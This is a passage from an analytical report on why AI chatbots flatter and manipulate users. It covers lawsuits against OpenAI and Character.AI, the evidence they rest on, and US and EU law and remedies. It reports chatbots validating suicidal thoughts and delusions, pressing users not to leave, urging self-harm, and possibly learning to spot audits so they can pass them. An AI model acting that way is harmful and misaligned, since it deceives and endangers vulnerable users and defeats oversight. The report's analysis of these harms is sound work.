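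Chen and Hiniker conclude that these systems "are designed to hold onto users tightly", but their interviews support only the narrower claim that some users experience them that way. They did not study how any company made its decisions, and they recruited partly by approaching people who had posted about their AI relationships, who may have had unusually intense experiences. In a one-page summary, *Risks in the AI Companion App Ecosystem*, Brigham and colleagues say more cautiously that the features they saw "might function" as manipulative patterns and need further study.

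### What companies accept responsibility for

The companies' terms of service suggest how they would answer these findings. Rauh and colleagues report that the terms of all five apps they studied implied that users alone were responsible for how the service worked, including what the model wrote and whether users stayed safe. This position is reasonable when someone deliberately writes an abusive character for their own use, but much less so for a subscription screen, a notification schedule or the default behaviour of a companion the user has just met.

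It also conflicts with the advertising. Joshi and colleagues found that Replika introduced itself to new users as "a companion that truly cares" and said it would help them manage stress and anxiety. A company that invites anxious people to rely on its chatbot has good reason to check how the chatbot responds when they try to leave.

The fixed features count as intended design, at least in the sense that companies meant them to increase use or sales. For generated goodbyes, the audits alone support a lower grade of responsibility. A company that sells an emotionally expressive character could foresee that the character might object when a user leaves, and could test for this in an afternoon with a list of goodbyes. Since De Freitas and colleagues published their results in August 2025, the companies behind the five commercial apps they named have had less excuse for not knowing. If one of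 those companies has confirmed the problem and left it in place, its responsibility rises to the grade of "known and accepted".

To determine whether a company intended its app to keep users from leaving, an investigator would need the system prompts, the company's persona instructions and the results of any A/B tests on goodbyes. An instruction such as "discourage the user from leaving" would prove intent for that app, while an instruction to let users go politely, which the model failed to follow, would suggest that the company did not intend the behaviour.

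## Court filings and state investigations

Outsiders rarely see a company's system prompts or A/B test results, but a lawsuit can force the company to hand them over. Families and state governments have sued OpenAI and Character.AI over how their chatbots treat users, and many of these plaintiffs allege that OpenAI built ChatGPT to flatter. So far, the suits contain many accusations about why ChatGPT flatters but little evidence from inside the company.

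### Allegations, documents and findings

A complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, consists of allegations that the plaintiff needs some basis for but does not have to prove yet. Plaintiffs often make claims "on information and belief", meaning they think something is true but do not know it first-hand. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI uses that phrase for everything except the defendants' public statements.

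During discovery, each side in a lawsuit can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. Internal documents are usually better evidence than a complaint, because employees wrote them at the time and mostly for each other, though a lawyer can still quote them selectively. State investigators can also demand records before they sue, as 42 states did by subpoena in June 2026, but a subpoena by itself doesn't prove wrongdoing.

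A finding is a decision by a judge or jury about what happened, made after hearing both sides. A ruling that lets a case continue is not a finding, because the judge usually assumes the allegations are true and asks whether the law would then offer a remedy.

Apparently no court has yet made a finding about why a chatbot flatters its users. The complaints against OpenAI quote no internal company records about sycophancy and rely instead on chat logs, press reports, academic studies and documents that OpenAI published.

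### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. In their *First Amended Complaint*, filed in October, they allege that GPT-4o validated his suicidal thoughts and drew him away from his family.

The Raines blame five product features: a memory that stored personal details, human-like expressions of empathy, "heightened sycophancy", replies that prolonged conversations, and constant availability. They allege that OpenAI engineered the flattery to win users' trust, get them to disclose personal information and keep them talking.

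The Raines' main source for their claim of flattery is OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o gave answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous", but OpenAI wrote that about the update it launched on 24 and 25 April, two weeks after Adam died. He may have used the late-March version, which Altman also seems to have considered too sycophantic, but he had been talking to ChatGPT since September 2024. The Wall Street Journal's later report that OpenAI had trained earlier versions of GPT-4o on users' choices is more relevant to his case than the admission.

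The plaintiffs have better evidence about how OpenAI changed its rules on self-harm, because they can quote the rules. OpenAI's 2022 guidelines told ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. In May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, the company published its first Model Spec, which told the assistant to give users in distress "a space" to feel heard, to encourage them to seek support, and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on risky situations, which still said that the assistant must not encourage or enable it.

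These documents prove that OpenAI chose to keep ChatGPT talking to people in distress, but not why it did so. A *News Alert* (2025) summarising the amended complaint asserts that OpenAI made both changes "to increase user engagement", but none of the passages the Raines quote gives that reason. OpenAI could also have worried that a flat refusal would leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to. The Raines also somewhat overstate the change, because they read the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide when the text they reproduce covers only certain kinds of content. The Model Spec contained a rule against flattery, which counts against using it as proof that OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to flatter.

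Other parts of the complaint have weaker support. The claim that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing for GPT-4o into one week comes from press reports. Even if true, a longer test might not have caught the flattery, because OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process until after April 2025. The Raines also allege that internal data showed a sharp rise in mental health crises among users after the May 2024 change. Such data would be strong evidence that OpenAI knew of a danger, but the Raines allege this only on information and belief and quote no document.

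According to TIME (2025), the amendment changed the family's theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, and their lawyers will have to prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them. That standard is closer to "known and accepted" than to "intended" in this report's grades of responsibility. The family could meet it without proving that anyone at OpenAI wanted a flattering chatbot.

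OpenAI answered in November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but said that ChatGPT did not cause it and had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It also said he had told the chatbot that he had suicidal thoughts years before he began using it. The company further argued that his "misuse" of ChatGPT contributed to the harm, since its terms prohibit asking for advice about suicide, TechSpot reports. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

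OpenAI's reported defence concerns what caused Adam's death, so a jury could accept it without considering what caused ChatGPT's flattery. In Fortune's (2025) coverage of the suit, the company came closest to addressing that flattery when it said GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o.

### Florida's claim that sycophancy is a feature

Florida, which sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, makes the argument most directly that chatbots flatter and manipulate users because of how companies design them. Its complaint calls sycophancy "a design feature" and alleges that OpenAI makes money when ChatGPT affirms whatever users tell it. Florida says ChatGPT avoids saying no, imitates a supportive friend, remembers personal details by default and suggests ways to continue the conversation. It alleges that people then talk for longer, which gives OpenAI more training data and leads some of them to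 buy a more expensive subscription.

The motive is plausible, but the state infers it mostly from ChatGPT's behaviour. The only support the complaint gives directly after the words "This is purposeful" is that ChatGPT's replies tend to prolong conversations. Models can learn to do this from users' approval without anyone asking them to, as Williams and colleagues showed in simulated training.

Florida also describes sycophancy as a feature "rolled out in 2025". OpenAI made the trait worse in April 2025 but cannot have introduced it that year, because Anthropic's researchers had already found it in leading assistants in 2023.

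To show the scale of the problem, Florida cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, which found that ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". The ratio does not separate deserved agreement from flattery, and the right answer to many questions people ask chatbots is yes. The state also cites the MIT and OpenAI trial, which linked heavy use to loneliness, though OpenAI's summary calls the link "not causal".

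The complaint's account of Allan Brooks is more persuasive about harm. Brooks, who had not finished high school, came to believe over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT that he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. When he asked whether it was real, ChatGPT told him it was. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, examined the logs and found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. ChatGPT also told Brooks that he needed a paid subscription to develop the theory further, and he bought one. The complaint comes closest here to connecting flattery with revenue in a particular case. But the model generated the sales pitch, so it is weak evidence of a plan unless OpenAI had trained or instructed ChatGPT to sell subscriptions this way.

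Florida's complaint quotes some private records, including a 2017 diary entry in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked himself, "Financially what will take me to $1B?" The diary became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. The entry suggests that Brockman cared about money, but he wrote it years before ChatGPT existed. The complaint also has 31 paragraphs about Altman's management and honesty. They may matter to a jury, but they do not explain how OpenAI trained its models.

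More surprisingly, Florida cites neither the New York Times article nor the Wall Street Journal article in which employees described how OpenAI trained and updated GPT-4o. Both had been published by June 2026, and they support Florida's case better than most of what it cites.

The state may not need to prove the point about sycophancy to win, because its lists of unfair practices do not mention sycophancy by name. The lists do include false displays of human emotion and features that promote "compulsive, prolonged, and unhealthy use."

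### Similar claims in other suits

Many private plaintiffs make the same accusation in stronger words. Brooks alleges in his *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be "addictive, deceptive and sycophantic", knowing it would cause depression and psychosis in some users. A woman suing as Jane Doe claims in her *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) that OpenAI designed GPT-4o "to never say no". The *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), brought over another death, alleges that OpenAI built the model "to maximize engagement" and foster emotional dependency.

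The suits give separate accounts of what ChatGPT told different people, but they mostly repeat one theory of why it did so. Brooks and the Raines, for example, say in almost the same sentence that the harm was no "glitch" but the predictable result of deliberate design choices. The number of suits therefore adds less support for that theory than it seems to.

The same caution applies to the lawsuits that eight states filed against OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states filed separately but share counsel, and that large passages of their complaints are identical. The suits therefore amount to one coordinated accusation rather than eight independent investigations.

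According to an Associated Press report carried by AsiaOne, the states allege that ChatGPT pretends to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on teenagers and vulnerable people. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. The states call the harms foreseeable and accuse OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety testing. The report mentions no internal document supporting the claim about agreeableness.

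OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and consults outside experts on the chatbot's behaviour. It introduced a version for teenagers in August, and the states' allegations may all concern events before then. The company also said that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, though a small number could be using it far more. The Raines allege that Adam was spending 3.7 hours a day on it by March 2025.

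California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November. The summary in Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) describes accusations of deceptive safety claims and dangerous models but does not mention flattery.

### What the complaints rest on

| Allegation | Who makes it | Support offered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI designed ChatGPT to flatter so that people would keep talking | The Raines, Florida | OpenAI's post on the April 2025 update, chat logs, press reports and studies |
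| OpenAI told ChatGPT to stay in conversations about self-harm | The Raines | OpenAI's published rules |
| OpenAI cut GPT-4o's safety testing to a week | The Raines, Florida | Press reports and former employees' public remarks |
| Internal data showed more users in crisis after OpenAI changed its rules | The Raines | Information and belief |
| A user warned Character.AI about an abusive chatbot | Kentucky | An email to the company |

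The last row comes from Kentucky's lawsuit against Character.AI, the clearest case so far of hidden material becoming public. The state sued in January 2026 and released previously redacted parts of its complaint in October. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes exchanges from 2025 in which chatbots insulted a user about their weight and encouraged people to starve or injure themselves. In March 2025, a user emailed the company's help centre to report a chatbot that had mocked their mental health and told them to kill themselves.

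The email is evidence of what the company had been told. If Character.AI read it and left the chatbot unchanged, there would be a strong case for calling that chatbot's behaviour "known and accepted", but Oberoi does not report what the company did next. The circumstances of the conversations are also unclear, including whether a user had written the characters to be cruel. Character.AI has since restricted open-ended chats for minors and added tools for users in crisis. Oberoi tried to reproduce the behaviour but could not.

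These exchanges show that a chatbot can harm people without pleasing them. They are not a good test of the two main accounts of flattery, because they mix encouragement of harmful wishes, which can be sycophantic, with insults to the user, which are nearly the opposite.

### Where the cases stand

| Case | Latest step reported |
|---|---|
| Raine and related California suits | Coordinated in San Francisco in January 2026, then paused until a trial judge was assigned |
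| Soelberg estate's federal suit | OpenAI failed to stop it |
| Florida v. OpenAI | Filed in June 2026, with a request for a jury trial |
| Eight states v. OpenAI | Filed in October 2026 |
| California v. OpenAI | Filed in November 2026 |
| Kentucky v. Character.AI | Redacted passages released in October 2026 |

Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request to coordinate the California suits against OpenAI. A San Francisco court will handle the pretrial work, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 suits, while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12. Coordination could make it easier to learn how OpenAI trained GPT-4o, because the plaintiffs can seek the same records together.

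The few rulings so far deal with other questions. In April 2026, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account blocked until a further hearing, as Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports. The order was an emergency measure to protect the woman suing, and the judge did not need to decide why ChatGPT had fed the man's delusions.

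The Soelberg suit concerns a man who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly validated his belief that she was spying on him. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the case will go on, but this does not establish that the allegations are true. In an earlier case against Character.AI, the judge let most of the claims proceed and rejected the company's free speech argument, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

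OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI might still have foreseen that its chatbot would flatter people, even if it could not have foreseen this crime.

The public may still not learn why a company's chatbot flatters or manipulates. OpenAI filed Adam's chat transcripts under seal, according to the news story *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*, and a company could ask for the same secrecy for its training records. The parties could also settle, as Meta did in August 2026 when it agreed to pay \$18 billion, ending a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media. A settlement can compensate people and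 change a product without anyone deciding why the company built it that way.

### Records that could decide the question

Four kinds of record would tell us more about OpenAI's motives than another complaint could.

| Record | Would support a motive to flatter | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward weightings, with the reasons for each change | Staff gave users' ratings more weight because flattering answers brought people back | Staff wanted more useful answers and did not expect flattery |
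| A/B results | Managers saw flattery and return visits rise together, and chose that version for this reason | Managers saw only overall scores that did not measure flattery |
| Launch memos | A memo proposed more validation as a way to reach a growth target | A memo listed flattery as a fault to fix |
| Warnings before launch | A manager defended the flattery because it increased use | The warning never reached the people who approved the launch |

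An expert with access to OpenAI's reward signals could also use the reward records to test the user-preference account. The expert could take pairs of answers, one flattering and one correcting the user, and score each pair with and without the thumbs-up signal. If the flattering answers scored higher only when that signal was included, users' approval had made the difference, and the expert could calculate how much OpenAI would have had to reduce the signal's weight to prevent it. If they scored higher either way, the company would have to look for the cause elsewhere in its training.

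The most important records for the Raines are those from before the April 2025 update, because Adam used ChatGPT from September 2024 until his death.

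## What different laws need to know about the cause

Most of the laws that could apply to chatbot flattery depend on what the product did or what a careful company would have foreseen, so a regulator seldom has to prove that the company wanted its chatbot to flatter people. Under a few laws, it matters what the company actually knew, often for deciding how severely to punish it.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What it asks about the company's state of mind |
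|---|---|---|
| US bans on unfair and deceptive practices | In force | Nothing, though penalties can depend on it |
| Negligence (US state law) | In force | What a reasonable company would have foreseen |
| Defective design (US state law) | In force | Usually whether the risk was foreseeable |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | In force | Whether the company took the care expected of its trade |
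| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | In force since February 2025 | No intent needed, on the Commission's reading, but precautions matter |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | For some duties, whether it knows that a user is a minor |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposed in September 2026 | Whether a feature is likely to create dependency |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed in November 2026 | For addictive features, whether it designed or could foresee the effect |
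| US GUARD Act | Approved by a Senate committee in April 2026 | Knowledge or reckless disregard |

### Unfair and deceptive practices in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Most states have similar laws, and Florida's law requires courts to give "great weight" to the FTC's interpretations.

Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause "substantial injury" that is "not reasonably avoidable by consumers themselves" and "not outweighed by countervailing benefits to consumers or to competition". The test does not mention intent, so the FTC could bring a case without knowing why a chatbot flattered people.

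Injury would probably be the hardest part to prove in an FTC unfairness case over the April 2025 ChatGPT update. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, financial loss and health risks count as injury, but emotional harm "will not ordinarily make a practice unfair". A reply endorsing a user's decision to stop taking medication would therefore count for more than many replies that gave people too high an opinion of their business ideas. The FTC would also have to connect the injury to the few days when the update was live.

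The FTC would have a better case that users could not avoid the harm. OpenAI gave everyone the update by default and did not warn them that ChatGPT's behaviour had changed. Even a warning might not have been enough, because people in the warning-label experiment were still swayed by a chatbot they had been told might flatter them. OpenAI could reply that many users spotted the flattery at once and could discount it, but the people most at risk were probably those who did not notice it.

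User preference is a real defence when the FTC weighs benefits, because enjoying a product is a benefit to users. But under the policy statement, the FTC weighs the benefits of the practice itself, which here is the flattery and not ChatGPT as a whole. OpenAI would need to show that people valued the update more than they would have without the flattery. Its A/B test would not show this, because it did not isolate the flattery.

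Deception is a separate test. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. Users' preferences are irrelevant to this test, because people can enjoy a product they have been misled about.

The case against the April update would depend on what OpenAI had told its customers. Sam Altman's announcement that the update improved "both intelligence and personality" is probably too vague to be a factual claim. OpenAI had published guidelines that its models should not flatter users, but the company could argue that these guidelines described an aim. A companion app that tells users it "truly cares" makes a more specific promise, as does a chatbot that tells a user to buy a subscription because his imaginary discovery requires it.

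The company's state of mind can still affect the penalty. Florida's statute allows civil penalties for wilful violations, and it counts a violation as wilful if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. A company that could foresee a problem and never tested for it might therefore pay the same penalty as one that knew about it.

### Negligence and defective design

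A company is negligent if it owes someone a duty of care, fails to take reasonable care and thereby causes them harm. American judges sometimes express reasonable care as a comparison, which Judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of that harm. Suppose that a sycophancy test costs \$100,000 and would remove a 2% chance of harm worth \$20 million. The expected harm is 0.02 × \$20 million = \$400,000, so a company that skipped the test would have been negligent. Courts rarely have such exact numbers, but the formula shows why a cheap test is hard to excuse skipping when a product has hundreds of millions of users.

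Users' preference for OpenAI's April 2025 update could count against the company in a negligence claim. By then, published research had linked training on people's approval to flattery and, in simulations, to targeted manipulation. A careful developer would have had reason to check what users were approving of if the ratings were unusually good but its own testers disliked the model's manner. The good ratings help explain why OpenAI released the update, but a company can be negligent even if it made an honest mistake.

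A plaintiff must also show that the missing precaution would have prevented their own injury, which is often harder than showing carelessness. Evidence about the April update does little to prove this for someone harmed before it, such as Adam Raine.

Product liability depends more on the product than on the maker's conduct. Courts in many states ask whether a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the foreseeable risks. California, where the Raines are suing, has two tests for a defective design, which its Supreme Court set out in *Barker v. Lull* (1978). A plaintiff can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Or the plaintiff can show that the design caused the injury, and the company then has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

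For the April update, the obvious alternative design is the same model with less weight on users' thumbs-up ratings. The previous version is a weaker example because Altman thought it flattered people too. GPT-5 is evidence that OpenAI could substantially reduce sycophancy a few months later, though the company would argue that it did not yet have the methods to do so in April. In California, a plaintiff can generally use a company's later improvements as evidence of a design defect, but not as proof of negligence.

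Users' preference is a partial defence in a design case, because courts consider whether the safer product would have been worse in other ways. OpenAI could point to the people who found GPT-5 cold and asked for GPT-4o back. The plaintiff could answer that the court should compare GPT-4o with a friendly model that corrects dangerous mistakes, and that OpenAI would have to show why it could not have built one.

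There is also some doubt about whether a chatbot is a "product". In a 2025 ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case over a teenager's death, a federal judge allowed product liability claims about the design of Character.AI's app, but not about the ideas its characters expressed. Flattery is hard to classify this way because a chatbot's tendency to agree is part of its design, but users encounter it in the opinions the chatbot gives about, for example, their marriage or medication.

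A new EU directive on defective products treats software as a product. It applies only to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, so it does not cover the April update. The harm it covers includes medically recognised psychological harm. The injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the company was at fault.

Motive matters most when a jury considers punitive damages. California allows them if there is clear and convincing evidence of "oppression, fraud, or malice", and malice includes a wilful and conscious disregard for others' safety. Evidence that managers had read the testers' concerns about excessive validation could therefore greatly help a plaintiff, even if nobody at OpenAI had wanted the flattery.

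### Manipulation under the EU's AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully manipulative" techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of substantially changing people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

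In the ban's wording, "purposefully" suggests that somebody must have meant to manipulate, while "the effect" suggests that results are enough. The European Commission's guidelines resolve this conflict by applying "purposefully" to techniques that are designed to undermine people's choices or that "objectively aim" to do so, which means no human has to intend the manipulation. One of the Commission's examples is a system that learns to manipulate because reinforcement learning from human feedback "can be 'gamed'" that way.

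On this reading, a company cannot defend itself by saying that users preferred the behaviour. According to Evans and Nance, lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright, the Commission had described how training a model on approval can lead it to manipulate in guidelines published on 4 February 2025. OpenAI released its update less than three months later.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a system does not count as using purposefully manipulative techniques if the manipulation is "merely incidental" and the provider has taken appropriate measures against likely significant harm. These measures include careful design, testing before release and controls for users. OpenAI tested the April update, but not for sycophancy, so it would have to argue that its other precautions were enough.

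Proving harm would still be difficult. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes a "high threshold" with some highly subjective elements, and says regulators must show a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm. A reply that led someone to give up necessary medication might meet that threshold, but praise for a silly café idea would fall far short. The Commission gives a similar example, a well-being chatbot that encourages users to exercise without rest or water, and says the ban would apply even if the provider had not intended this.

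The Commission also mentions companion apps whose human-like features make people emotionally dependent, which could lead to suicidal behaviour. A single message that makes a user feel guilty for leaving and keeps them online for another minute would probably not be harmful enough, but a long pattern of such messages might be.

The Commission's reading does not bind the courts, so a company could ask them to give more weight to "purposefully". It could cite the Commission's own guidelines, which say that the bans should be interpreted narrowly because they carry the heaviest fines. But if the ban required human intent, the words "or the effect" would add little. The dispute makes little practical difference for the April update because, although the ban already applied, the Act's provisions on fines did not take effect until August 2025.

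### EU consumer law and the proposals to extend it

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has a lower threshold because it does not require significant harm. A practice is unfair if it falls short of "professional diligence" and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. It can be unlawful even if nobody has yet made a bad decision because of it.

Economic behaviour covers more than buying things. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposed Act would write into law an existing interpretation that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision". OpenAI's evidence that people returned more often to the April model could then count against the company. If an investigator showed that unearned praise had brought them back, the return visits would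 be evidence that the praise had distorted their decisions. It would be ordinary competition if they had returned because the model was more useful.

The Digital Fairness Act would replace the directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Its Article 10(1) would forbid online interfaces designed or operated in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). This test also depends on the likely effect. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for the largest cross-border infringements. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to negotiate the text, and it would apply 12 months after entering into force.

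The proposal is less strict about addictive features. Companies would have to let people switch off features "designed, or reasonably foreseen, to encourage compulsive use", according to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Because of the word "foreseen", a company could not escape this duty by saying that it never wanted compulsive use. The day before the proposal's publication, *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), on the Chinese news site 东方财富网, reported that a leaked draft covered AI systems that simulate relationships to prolong conversations.

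Even so, this duty would miss much of the problem. A chatbot can endorse a dangerous medical belief in a two-minute conversation without making anyone use it compulsively. Lawyers could also dispute whether a generated reply is part of an "online interface", as a button is. If it is not, the general rule against manipulation would cover a companion app's exit screen that begs the user to stay, but perhaps not a message from the app's character making the same plea. The Act's broader ban on unfair practices would then have to cover that message.

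The Commission has gone further for children by proposing the KIDS Act, which would require companies to avoid simulating relationships with minors in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". It would apply to general chatbots as well as companion apps. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, asks how a provider can test for a harm that may emerge only over time. Trials like the four-week ones with adults are one possible method, but researchers would need strong safeguards before testing whether a chatbot makes children dependent on it.

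### American laws written for chatbots

California's SB 243 regulates chatbots that can meet a user's "social needs" and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Operators must have a protocol for suicidal users and, if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, must disclose that the chatbot is AI. When an operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default remind them to take a break at least every three hours. Injured users can sue for their losses or \$1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

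SB 243 does not prohibit a chatbot from agreeing with a user who is wrong. Even if ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot, OpenAI could have followed every rule in the law and still released the April update. An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent their chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, similarly focuses on suicide risk and reminders that the companion is not human.

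Another California bill, AB 1064, came much closer to regulating sycophancy. It would have barred companion chatbots for children if they were foreseeably capable of prioritising "validation of the user's beliefs, preferences, or desires over factual accuracy" or the child's safety. The standard was very strict, since nearly any language model can occasionally do this. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, warning that it could lead to a total ban on minors using these products.

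The GUARD Act, a bill in Congress, would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to disclose that they are not human. *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office, says the bill would also create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves. The law firm Covington notes that the bill covers companies that make chatbots available when they know of such dangers or recklessly disregard them. That standard makes sense for a crime, but a company that merely failed to test for a foreseeable problem might escape the penalties.

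Two senators introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, one of several other federal proposals, in June 2026, partly in response to "unhealthy emotional dependence", according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). That month the House passed a package on children's online safety by 267 votes to 117, but left out the duty of care that senators consider essential, according to Stanciuc's *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (2026). A duty of care matters here because it would cover harms that lawmakers had not thought to list.

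Congress could also override ("pre-empt") the states' laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for a proposal for a national framework that would override many of them but spare those on child safety. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. In June 2026, PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) still described states as filling a "policy vacuum left by Congress". If Congress does act, the effect on current lawsuits will depend on the law's wording. Most of them rely on negligence and general consumer protection law, which would remain in place if Congress displaced only state rules written for AI.

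### Which remedies work for which cause

Courts can often find a company liable without establishing why its chatbot flattered people. But the cause matters when choosing a remedy, because a rule aimed at the wrong cause may leave the behaviour unchanged.

| Remedy | If users' preferences are the cause | If deliberate design is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on named practices | Misses ordinary flattery and habits a model learns by itself | Works for fixed features, until companies invent new ones |
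| Limits on training for engagement | Fails if ratings still reward agreement | Removes a direct route, but companies may use a substitute |
| Sycophancy audit before release | Works if the test covers the relevant behaviour | Works if outsiders run it and the company cannot train for it |
| Disclosure of reward signals and A/B results | Identifies the cause but may not change demand | Exposes motive, unless the company avoids making records |
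| User controls | Fails for people who choose flattery | Fails if the company hides the control or sets a bad default |
| Rules for minors | Protects children, whatever they prefer | Protects children, but leaves the design in place for adults |

Bans on specific practices work well for text and layouts that a designer has created. The Digital Fairness Act would blacklist ten such practices, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The Commission could extend the list without new legislation, which would help it keep up as companies look for substitutes for the banned practices. A list works less well for generated replies, because banning particular phrases could push a model towards subtler tactics, as filtering did in the booking experiment.

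Limits on training for engagement need careful drafting. A rule against training on time spent or return visits would not have covered the thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI used to train the April update. A rule against all user feedback would go too far, because developers also need to hear when a chatbot is wrong or unhelpful, and it still would not stop a model from learning flattery from another model's answers. A more sensible rule would let companies use ratings but require them to check whether answers that agree with a mistaken user score higher.

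Audits depend least on knowing the cause, because they measure what the model does. An auditor could have found the April model's flattery whether it came from users' ratings, a manager's instruction or an accident. But a company that wants to keep flattery might choose an easy test or train the model to recognise when it is being tested. Outside auditors should therefore use some conversations that the company has not seen. They should also report results for vulnerable groups separately. Failing an audit also needs to have consequences. OpenAI has since said that problems with a model's behaviour can block a release, and a regulator could make that enforceable.

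Disclosure is most useful for resolving the dispute over causes. Georgetown Law's list of questions includes how companies separate accuracy from user satisfaction in training, how they track complaints about sycophancy, and how quickly they respond when they find harmful replies. The FTC can demand such information for a study without first accusing anyone of breaking the law. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test companion chatbots and make money from them.

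Disclosure rules could discourage companies from testing how their chatbots affect users. If a company must publish any A/B test on flattery and retention, its lawyers may advise it not to run one. Regulators could avoid this by requiring a basic set of tests and treating companies that run them honestly more leniently than those that avoid them. Publication alone would also do little if users read that a chatbot flatters them and like it anyway.

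User controls have the same weakness. A person who enjoys constant agreement has little reason to switch it off, so controls mostly help people who already dislike it. If the company benefits from flattery, it may bury the setting. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) compares the proposed off switch to cookie banners, which left people to protect themselves through tiresome menus. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn attention-maximising features off by default for everyone but rejected this, partly because it would disrupt businesses and consumers' experience. Among people who supported EU action in its consultation, 58% wanted such features to be opt-in. These respondents chose to take part, so the public as a whole may feel differently.

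Making role play and simulated emotion opt-in is a reasonable compromise for companion apps. Joshi and colleagues recommend this, along with simple ways to end a conversation. People could still choose a jealous character as a partner, but the app wouldn't give one by default to a lonely person who downloaded it for stress relief.

### Objections to regulating flattery

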